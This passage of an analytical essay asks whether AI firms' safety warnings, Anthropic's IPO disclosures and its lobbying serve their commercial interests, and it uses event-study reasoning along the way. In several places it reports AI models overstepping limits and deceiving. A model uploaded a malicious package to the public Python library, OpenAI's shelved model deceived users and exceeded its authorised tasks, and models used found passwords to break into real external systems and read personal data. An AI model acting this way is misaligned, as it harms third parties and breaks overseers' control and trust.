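OpenAI did attract money after it announced GPT-2. In March 2019 OpenAI, until then a nonprofit, set up a company in which investors could earn limited returns, and in July Microsoft invested $1 billion. But OpenAI's founders had been discussing a for-profit arm since 2017, and one of Microsoft's private reasons for investing later came out in the American government's antitrust case against Google. In June 2019 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote to Satya Nadella and Bill Gates that he had become "very, very worried" about how far Microsoft lagged behind Google in training large models. The legible parts of the email show Scott's fear of a competitor, but the court blacked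 out other passages that may contain further reasons, so GPT-2's reputation may also have helped.

In August 2019, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a model the same size as the one OpenAI had withheld. They had trained it with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November and reported no strong evidence of misuse. Its fear was premature, but spam and fake news sites written by much better models did become common after 2022. The episode is still weak evidence that OpenAI's warning was sincere, because the company had nothing to sell at the time and so lost no sales by holding the model back.

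### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had a great deal to sell by 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the general public. The company said the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic reasoned that attackers with such a model could find flaws faster than anyone could repair them, so it gave early access to about fifty organisations that make or maintain important software, including Apple, Google and Microsoft.

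These organisations were also customers, so "withheld" is only partly accurate. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use, after which they would pay five times the price of its best public model. It gave up the mass market but kept selling to some of the richest companies in the world. Anthropic may also have restricted access for a less noble reason, a shortage of computing power. Large models are expensive to run, and *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company has since admitted it underestimated how much computing power it would need.

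Security experts were divided. Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, called the announcement a successful publicity exercise. AISLE, a start-up with its own tools for finding flaws, gave small open-weight models some of the faulty code that Anthropic had described, and several of them spotted the problem. This test was easier than the one Mythos had passed, because AISLE had already picked out the few relevant lines from programs with millions of lines. Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" on a podcast and compared it to a firm that builds a bomb and then sells shelters. OpenAI was then restricting one of its own models, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to vetted security professionals.

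The later evidence mostly supports Anthropic's description of the model. The British government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts, though nobody was defending the simulated network. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 271 flaws that Mythos had found. Gangwar (2026) recalls in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that a successor, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to the real public library of Python software, which nobody had wanted it to do. A buyer who inferred from the April warning that Anthropic's models were good at breaking into computers would have been right.

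That makes it harder to say whether the warning made Anthropic money. It drew a great deal of publicity. Within days, the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve had called in the heads of large banks, which are major buyers of software, to discuss the model. But Anthropic's revenue was already growing fast. The day before the announcement, the company had reported that revenue was running at $30 billion a year, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025.

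The quarterly figures are also inconclusive. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) gives $16.8 billion for the third quarter, 45 per cent more than in the second. Together, these figures imply roughly $4.8 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second. Revenue thus more than doubled in the quarter that began with Mythos, then grew much more slowly in the quarter of the July break-in, the employees' statement and Amodei's September essay. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to disappointing models and stronger competition from OpenAI. If he is right, customers were paying for how well the models worked, and some switched when a rival's worked better, regardless of what either company said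 about AI catastrophe.

### The model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved it. Saachi Jain, who heads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

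The sales argument doesn't fit OpenAI's announcement well. When Anthropic said that Mythos was too good at finding flaws, it was also praising its engineers, whereas OpenAI was admitting that a product had failed. A bank choosing a program to handle its accounts would be put off to learn that OpenAI's latest one lies and exceeds its instructions. An investor would notice that OpenAI had lost its main autumn release while Anthropic was preparing to list its shares.

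Shelving a faulty product may still be sensible business. A model that ignored its limits inside a customer's systems could have cost OpenAI more in lawsuits and lost contracts than a delay did, and the company could hope that buyers would trust the next model more. OpenAI released the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so it lost some weeks of sales of one product. Its shares were not trading on a stock exchange, so there was no daily share price from which to judge how investors reacted.

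### What Anthropic told investors

Companies can exaggerate in essays and interviews at little legal risk. The risk is greater in a registration statement, the document a company must file before it sells shares to the American public. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if the statement is false about something important or is misleading because it leaves out a fact, and they generally don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. A company that frightened the public while telling shareholders there was nothing to fear would be taking a serious legal risk.

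Two days after Jacob Coxon resigned, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) asked how lawyers would handle the possible end of civilisation, which it called "a doozy of a risk factor", and tried drafting the wording. Anthropic published its own risk factors on 26 October. It told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company shared this concern, as *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports. It added that any single insurer, and perhaps even the whole insurance industry, might be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophic AI accident.

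Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risks among Anthropic's 335, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX, which had gone public in June. By Mills's count, Anthropic's risk section had 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's when it went public as Facebook. Length alone shows little about fear of extinction, since the second-longest section in the same comparison, at 50,400 words, came from Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers.

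Legal liability also mostly encourages companies to disclose more risks. Shareholders sue when the share price collapses because of a danger nobody told them about, but they rarely sue because a company listed a danger that never materialised. Careful lawyers therefore include every risk they can think of, so a sentence about existential risk in a prospectus is weak evidence that anybody at the company is seriously worried about it.

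Specific facts are better evidence, because a company would be liable for inventing them. Anthropic disclosed that, during tests of hacking skills, four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. In one case, Mills reports, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more passwords, changed settings and opened somebody's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no sign that the models were pursuing goals beyond the tasks it had given them. These disclosures support the claim that the models are hard to contain, but they are much weaker evidence about whether such models could kill everyone.

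The tone of Anthropic's prospectus fits poorly with the sales argument. If fear attracts capital, one would expect the prospectus to contain most of it, but Mowshowitz found that it mentioned existential risk only briefly. He thought the company was playing down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety, and writes that it wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. Its executives and lawyers apparently judged that investors would prefer less alarm than Amodei expresses in his essays.

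But the founders did mention danger in a letter to prospective shareholders, writing that they had started Anthropic in large part to help the world gain AI's benefits and "avoid its dangers". Ortutay thinks the combination of enormous risk and enormous potential is, in some ways, the company's main selling point. That is a more careful version of the critics' argument, in which the company sells its own caution and the danger makes that caution worth paying for.

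### The flotation

Investors had the chance to read the warnings before Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The company and its existing shareholders had sold shares at $83 each for $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. The previous record was the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, 17 per cent above the offer price, while the Nasdaq index fell 2.3 per cent.

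A company can tell investors that its technology might threaten humanity and still raise more money than any company before it. The warning clearly didn't scare off enough investors to matter. Nobody can test directly whether it attracted any, because the sale can't be rerun with a milder prospectus. SpaceX raised almost as much with a risk section less than half as long, which suggests that investors didn't need 93 pages of risks to persuade them to buy. Anthropic's revenue had roughly tripled in two quarters, which seems a sufficient reason to want the shares.

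The enthusiasm faded within the week. On 24 November the price fell as low as $75.61 and closed at $81.91, below the offer price, according to Faridi (2026) in *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*. Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) found no clear cause. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*, quotes one analyst who called the fall "the real price discovery", meaning that investors were only now working out what the company was worth.

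### A training delay and a rising share price

The announcement that looks most like proof of the sales argument came on Monday 30 November, when Amodei published a second essay on slowing AI development, which also proposed legislation. He disclosed that Anthropic had postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the delay would last at least six weeks and that Anthropic would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay. The share price rose $14.57 that day, or 15.9 per cent, to $106.45.

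Anthropic postponed the first stage of building a future product, although some headlines described a paused release, including that of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The company went on selling its existing products, so the delay would not reduce revenue for months, if it did at all.

By the close Anthropic was worth $1.42 trillion, about $190 billion more than on the previous trading day, according to 정 (2026), in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*, a report from the South Korean news site iNews24. The gain alone does not show that investors were rewarding Anthropic for being careful, or for sounding dangerous. Economists have a method for checking such explanations.

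### Separating news from noise

An *event study* compares what a share did on the day of an announcement with what it would probably have done anyway. The difference is the *abnormal return*:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

The market return is the day's percentage change in a broad index. β (beta) measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market. A share with a β of 1.5 tends to rise 1.5 per cent when the market rises 1 per cent. α (alpha) is the share's average return on days when the market doesn't move. Researchers usually estimate both from several months or a year of earlier trading. They also measure how much the share's daily returns typically differ from the formula's predictions on ordinary days. This standard deviation is the noise.

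Suppose α is 0 and β is 1.5, and a share rises 6 per cent on a day when the market gains 1 per cent. The formula predicts a rise of 1.5 per cent, so the abnormal return is 4.5 per cent. If daily noise is 3 per cent, that is 1.5 standard deviations. Chance alone would produce a movement at least that large, up or down, on about one day in seven or eight. That is too common to support any conclusion, and researchers generally look for about two standard deviations or more.

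Anthropic's rise was much bigger than the one in this example, but so was the noise. 30 November was only the share's seventh trading session, so there are just five earlier daily returns from which to estimate α, β and the noise, too few for a useful estimate of β. The choice of β makes little difference here, because the Nasdaq index rose only 1.45 per cent that day, by 정's figures. With an α of 0 and a β of 1.5, the abnormal return is 13.7 per cent. Doubling β to 3 would still give 11.5 per cent.

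Everything therefore depends on the noise.

| Assumed daily noise | Abnormal return of 13.7% in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 3% | 4.6 |
| 6% | 2.3 |
| 8% | 1.7 |

Anthropic's shares lost about 11 per cent over their second and third sessions, fell another 5 per cent in the fourth, and gained 12 per cent over the next two. Those movements imply daily noise of nearly 8 per cent. On that rough estimate, the jump on 30 November was less than two standard deviations, and with so few earlier returns a statistician would demand closer to three. If daily noise were 3 per cent, which would be plausible for a mature company, the jump would be 4.6 standard deviations and overwhelming evidence that something had happened. The shares had also risen almost as much in the two sessions before Amodei published anything.

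### What else happened that day

Even a clearly abnormal return would show only that some news had moved the price, not which news. Investors had plenty of other news that day. Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic's models could defeat encryption, and the company then published a paper on the subject, which it said had no practical consequences yet. 정 cites a Reuters report that Anthropic had found a weakness in encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Shares in security companies rose, Cloudflare's by 11.9 per cent and Palo Alto Networks' by 10.1 per cent. Alphabet, which owns Google and a large stake in Anthropic, gained 7.4 per cent. Some investors may also have been buying a share that had looked cheap the week before.

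Axios had published *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) by 9.07 a.m. in New York, 23 minutes before trading began, so investors knew about the delay when the market opened. The shares opened roughly 7 per cent higher, according to Nolan, but more than half of the day's gain came afterwards. Investors may have needed time to read the 4,000-word essay, but they are at least as likely to have been reacting to something else.

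Part of the news was also old. Anthropic had disclosed in its October prospectus that it delayed pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to improve its defences against theft of the model's parameters. Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) reported this on the day of the filing, five weeks before the jump. If Amodei meant the same delay, the share price should already have reflected much of it, and his concession was less new than it sounded. If he meant a second delay, Anthropic had given up more time than the headlines suggested.

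*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also contained reassurance for shareholders, since it called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Six days earlier, Axios had reported that some Anthropic employees wanted to stop training stronger models. Investors who had feared a halt were presumably relieved to learn on 30 November that there would be a six-week delay instead. If so, the shares rose because the warning was milder than expected.

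Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price on 24 November, the day of the earlier Axios report that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI had said their models were too dangerous to release. On the critics' theory, that report should have excited investors. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026) shows that the price was already dropping before the market opened, so it would be wrong to blame the report for the fall. The claim that Amodei's warning caused Monday's rise deserves the same scepticism.

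### Could slowing down suit the companies' finances?

A company can profit from its own warnings in another way. In September, days after Amodei first called for a slowdown, Semafor's technology editor, Albergotti (2026), argued in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* that the proposal had more to do with money than with safety. Albergotti suggested that spending billions on a race to build the most capable models "may not be the best sales pitch".

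A frontier company spends heavily to train a model, rivals match it within months, and the company must train another before the first has earned back its cost. If every company slowed down together, each model would stay competitive for longer and profits would arrive sooner. A firm about to ask the public for $81 billion had an obvious interest in looking less likely to need ever more money. Airlines and steelmakers would also like to agree to expand more slowly, but competition law generally forbids it.

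Anthropic's accounts support this only in part. Mills puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at $750 billion, and some of those contracts require minimum payments regardless of use. A slower race would not cancel the contracts and could leave Anthropic paying for idle machines. Nor was the company desperate for cash. Mowshowitz calculates that it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised before the flotation, and that its operations brought in more cash than they used in the first half of 2026. But computing power is scarce, and chips that aren't training a new model can serve paying customers, so a training delay may cost Anthropic less than it appears to.

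Albergotti's argument applies best to a slowdown that binds every company. A company that slows down alone gets no relief from competition and may lose customers to rivals that don't. Mowshowitz had concluded from the October filing that Anthropic would not pace development on its own, beyond letting in outside evaluators, but in November it did so for six weeks. Amodei argued that six weeks is "substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also said that it was moving more than 100 employees, including senior staff, from building models to safety and security work, and would wait 14 days before using a new model to help develop its successor. A company interested only in its share price could have published the essay without reassigning anyone.

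### What caution earns and what it costs

Amodei is fairly open about how responsible practices help Anthropic recruit. He writes that thousands of people have joined the company and that many chose it for one of those practices. He tells them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, so that those companies will copy the practice. He has noticed a similar effect among customers and in the media. In a business where a few hundred researchers can decide which company leads, this advantage in hiring is worth a great deal of money. It doesn't require anyone to be insincere, but it means that outsiders can't treat Anthropic's safety work as pure sacrifice.

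The same essay says that Anthropic has at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even though it hurts the company in the near term, but adds that sometimes it doesn't, and that occasionally circumstances leave it no choice. This seems a fair summary of Mythos, where Anthropic gave up the mass market but may not have had enough computers to serve it anyway.

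Some of the costs are easy to identify but hard to estimate. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic told shareholders that its safety measures might slow its progress against competitors and limit its revenue. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh "the pecuniary interests of our stockholders" against a public purpose. Investors had to accept that the two might conflict. Anthropic's warnings also give future plaintiffs evidence against it, and Amodei has opposed any weakening of companies' liability for harm, though weaker liability would reduce Anthropic's legal risk.

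Companies that warn of danger also make enemies, including among people who believe the warnings. Anthropic listed public backlash and sweeping regulation among the threats to its business, and said an accident at any frontier company could trigger them. Nolan reports that on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on AI systems that build better AI systems. Such systems are central to Anthropic's business plan, in Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus. Coxon spoke at the protest. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory. Amodei had signed the center's extinction statement in 2023.

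## Whether the rules companies ask for favour them

Warnings might also benefit an AI company by leading to laws that hurt its competitors, and share prices can't settle whether they do. Suppose a new law requires every AI developer to hire auditors, write safety plans and run a compliance office, at a fixed cost of $10 million a year. That would be 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company with revenue of $10 billion, but 50 per cent for a start-up with revenue of $20 million, and the start-up would probably close.

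The large company might even gain from the law. If it keeps half of each extra dollar of sales as profit and wins all of the start-up's customers, it earns another $10 million, enough to cover its own compliance bill. If a second start-up of the same size closes and the company wins those customers too, it makes a net profit from the law. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described this strategy in 1983 and called it *raising rivals' costs*.

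Lawmakers can reverse the effect by exempting small firms.

| Annual revenue | Cost if the law covers everyone | Cost if the law exempts firms under $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 50% | 0% |
| $600 million | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| $10 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The exemption gives the start-up a small advantage over the giant. The heaviest burden now falls on a company that has just outgrown the exemption. This might still protect the largest firms somewhat from mid-sized challengers, but a cost of 1.7 per cent of revenue seldom causes a growing business to fail.

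### Where California and New York drew the line

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, sets thresholds for both computing and revenue. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations (single additions or multiplications). The main duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks and following it, apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Covered developers with less revenue have lighter duties, such as reporting serious incidents.

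The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for their most capable models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended law uses California's two tests and takes effect in January 2027.

Reaching the threshold of 10²⁶ operations would cost roughly $139 million in chip rental. This assumes a chip that performs at most 10¹⁵ operations a second, manages 40 per cent of that in practice, and rents for $2 an hour, which works out to about 69 million chip-hours. A start-up with $20 million in revenue and no rich backers could not come close to affording that.

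The penalties are also small for any company big enough to face them. California can fine a developer at most $1 million per violation, about 0.003 per cent of what Anthropic took in during the first nine months of 2026. Either law would do little to help a company that wanted to burden its small competitors with paperwork.

### A threshold that misses most Claude models

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that the computing test works less well than lawmakers had assumed. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The figure includes training after pretraining, according to backslashN (2026) in the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*.

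SB 53 therefore doesn't require Anthropic, which endorsed the law, to publish a safety report when it releases most of its models. One reader, Vladimir Nesov, replied to the LessWrong post that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have exceeded the threshold, in which case the law still covers them. Anthropic publishes safety reports even when the law doesn't require them, but a less scrupulous company with equally efficient methods could release a very capable model in California without having to publish one.

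Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, drew the same conclusion. He said that relying on a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs alone had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ since June. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently.

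A company trying to capture its regulator would be unlikely to ask for a threshold that brings more of its own products under the law. But Anthropic kept the figures secret for most of the year, while legislators and outside experts worked from estimates that were too high.

David Sacks, a former White House adviser, thinks the lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations would hurt small developers. He said on 30 November that this is about a hundredth of what leading models require, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Four days later, Anthropic's disclosure undercut that comparison by showing that some leading models need less than a tenth of the 10²⁷ operations it implies.

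His worry about start-ups has more merit. On the assumptions above, 10²⁵ operations cost about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford, and the price falls as chips improve. Whether the rule would hurt such firms depends on the revenue test that goes with it. Rijo (2026) reports in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* that a draft federal bill Anthropic circulated in the autumn had both a 10²⁵ threshold and a $500 million revenue test. If the main duties apply only to developers that meet both tests, as in California, the rule would hurt few start-ups. The European Union already presumes that models above 10²⁵ operations pose a systemic risk, so the biggest American companies face that threshold in Europe whatever Congress does.

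### OpenAI in Washington and Brussels

The closest a frontier company has come to asking for protection from competitors was in May 2023, when OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. OpenAI had the most capable model at the time and enough lawyers to handle an application. A few days later, Altman and two colleagues wrote that companies and open-source projects should be free to build less capable models without licences or audits. That would have spared small firms, but any company trying to catch up with OpenAI would still have needed the government's permission.

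In Brussels, meanwhile, OpenAI was trying to weaken the AI Act, which legislators were about to pass. According to documents that *Time* magazine obtained in June 2023, OpenAI had sent European officials a paper on the law the previous September. OpenAI argued in it that a general-purpose system such as GPT-3 was not in itself high-risk, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. The high-risk category carried strict duties on documentation, data quality and human oversight. The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not put general-purpose systems in that category. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for much the same thing.

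The two positions are compatible in principle, since someone could sincerely want light rules for a modest program like GPT-3 and strict rules for a much more powerful successor. Still, OpenAI asked for leniency on an actual bill, while the strict rules it called for were not part of any bill.

Altman also dropped the idea of licences. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before companies could release AI models. If he had wanted licences mainly to keep competitors out, he would have had more reason to want them in 2025, when Chinese developers were giving away models nearly as good as OpenAI's. He may have changed his mind because a new president disliked regulation, or because OpenAI by then had far more products that a regulator could delay.

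### Three state bills

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to be able to shut such a model down, take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or comparable disasters, and submit to yearly audits. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI wrote that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state.

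Anthropic at first offered to support the bill only if legislators removed the state's power to punish a company before any harm had happened and dropped plans for a new regulatory body. The legislators accepted much of this, and Amodei then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he wasn't certain. Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models.

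Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, required companies to disclose their safety practices but not to have them audited. Anthropic endorsed it three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies as complying if they had already accepted Europe's voluntary code or an agreement with federal testers.

The companies responded more warmly to New York's RAISE bill once legislators had agreed to soften it. In June 2025 Jack Clark of Anthropic complained that its definitions were too broad and that its fines could endanger smaller companies, although it covered only developers that had spent $100 million on computing. By December both Anthropic and OpenAI supported it. A year after Clark's complaint, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* listed RAISE among the laws that Anthropic had helped to pass, which somewhat overstates the company's role.

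| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Signed the code in 2025 | Lobbied in 2022 to keep general-purpose systems out of the high-risk category; signed the code in 2025 | Refused to sign the code |
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Sought amendments, then gave cautious support | Opposed | Opposed |
| Ten-year ban on state AI laws (failed 2025) | Opposed | Had asked for relief from state laws | Lobbied for it |
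| SB 53 (law, 2025) | Endorsed | Wanted federal or European commitments to count as compliance | Called it a positive step after the signing |
| RAISE Act (law, 2025) | Criticised an early version, supported the final one | Supported the final version | Belonged to an alliance that called the bill unworkable |

Even a purely selfish large company would have opposed SB 1047, so the big companies' opposition doesn't prove, as is often claimed, that they aren't seeking regulatory capture. The bill didn't regulate small developers, so it would have cost the largest companies money without protecting them from competitors. Their opposition does refute the idea that these companies welcome any regulation because they can afford it.

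SB 53 required little change from Anthropic, which said when it endorsed the bill that the requirements would formalise what it and many other frontier developers already did. A rival with weaker safety practices had to spend money to catch up, so the law gave Anthropic a slight advantage. The law also made it harder for Anthropic to abandon its own practices later, which matters because companies do abandon them. In February 2026 *Time* reported that Anthropic had dropped its promise to stop training models if it couldn't guarantee adequate safeguards in advance.

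### Overriding the states

Companies that operate across the United States usually prefer one federal rule to fifty state ones. Congress can give them this through *preemption*, a provision in federal law that displaces state law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, with no federal safety rules to replace them. The *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to keep the ban. In March, OpenAI had asked the White House for relief from state laws in exchange for voluntary cooperation with the government.

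In a June *New York Times* article, Amodei attacked the proposed ten-year ban on almost all state AI regulation, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Anthropic's open opposition is the best evidence in its favour, because the ban would have benefited every AI company, including Anthropic, and opposing it annoyed the White House.

Later proposals offered federal rules in return for preempting state laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind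 twice a year. It also reports that labour unions and consumer advocates opposed the draft, complaining that it would take away protections states already gave their residents. The draft was good for small AI companies because the audits would fall on four of the largest developers.

### What Amodei asked for in 2026

Amodei made three sets of proposals in six months. In June he argued that laws requiring disclosure were no longer enough and that governments should regulate the most capable models somewhat like aircraft. An independent body would test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. The government could block or reverse a model's release if the risk was unacceptable. The tester could be a public agency or a private organisation that the government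 authorised and inspected. He also wanted safeguards to stop officials from using this power for political favouritism.

The September essay, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, added three steps:

- Every frontier company would give outside evaluators the access that its employees have, so that they could check whether the company kept its promises and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and asked governments to require it of its competitors.
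- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of these agreements would need government support, since competition law might otherwise forbid them.
- Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, including China, and deal with the problem of checking that everyone complied.

China's foreign ministry called the essay fearmongering, White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. But later that month, the White House agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei wants these talks to continue alongside strict controls on selling advanced chips to China.

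On 30 November Amodei outlined a federal law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Under the speed limit, every company would have to wait before using a new model to help develop the next one, as Anthropic now does. Amodei recommends a wait of more than 60 days, whereas Anthropic's own is 14 (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Anthropic is therefore asking its competitors to accept a longer wait than it has imposed on itself, but the law would bind Anthropic too. A company that waits 60 days while its rivals don't wait at all may not stay at the frontier long enough to influence anyone.

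Pacing also requires a way to decide when development has gone far enough. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in November that companies agree on common limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly a newly trained model predicts text. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a certain milestone. Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own figures, but he listed drawbacks to relying on loss. One difficulty is that the measure ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could respect the limit and still make its models much more capable.

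Which company gains from a limit depends on its form. A limit on the rate of progress preserves the current ranking, which favours the leader, while a common ceiling lets the other companies catch up. In September, when Anthropic was ahead, Amodei asked for limits on the rate of progress. This doesn't show that he chose that form for commercial reasons, since a rate limit is also the obvious response to concern about speed. But governments negotiating the details should know which company each version would help.

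### Karpf's objection

Dave Karpf, who studies politics and technology at George Washington University, accepts that Amodei means what he says. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, published in September, Karpf (2026) described the plan as "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic", which the company could revise whenever they got in its way. He argued that Amodei has consistently called only for regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage, such as making tests it already runs compulsory. Karpf thinks the basic mistake is to trust the industry to regulate itself. He wants the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, to pursue the companies for harm their products do.

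Karpf's most detailed criticism concerns the embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees. Karpf replied that banks let supervisors in because the government requires it and can fine them heavily. He also asked who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Karpf argued that evaluators who earn a fifth of what the employees beside them earn will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic, and that if the industry's investors pay them equally well, they will hardly be independent. The arrangement reminded him of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

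The best reply to Karpf is that he took one part of the plan for the whole. Three months earlier, Amodei had asked for compulsory testing and for a government power to block his own company's products, which isn't self-regulation. That power would threaten the company with the most capable models more than any other. In the September essay, Amodei also asked governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory, which would answer Karpf's point about the banks. Some legislators who had written binding laws wanted voluntary action too. Nine days before Amodei's essay, the sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois laws asked the companies to negotiate a pacing agreement that outsiders could verify. Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) explained in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* that AI was probably advancing faster than governments could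 act, and that they did not see such an agreement as a replacement for law.

Karpf's doubts about the evaluators have held up better. One of these evaluators is METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. As of 2025 it took no payment from AI companies, although it used free access to their models. In November it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative", explaining that the information could help other developers move faster. That is a fair reason, and METR had the right to tell readers that it had left things out, which Arthur Andersen never did for Enron's shareholders. But readers still had to take METR's word for its conclusions, and Anthropic decided what evidence they could see.

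White reports that Anthropic also chose not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing. No law required it to, and one missed test doesn't amount to a policy of avoiding tests, but it is an odd choice for a company that wants independent testing to be compulsory.

### From essay to bill

Yandle advised looking at the details of a rule, because they reveal a company's interests. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had shown to congressional offices, which gave outsiders a chance to examine its details. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) sets out the bill's terms.

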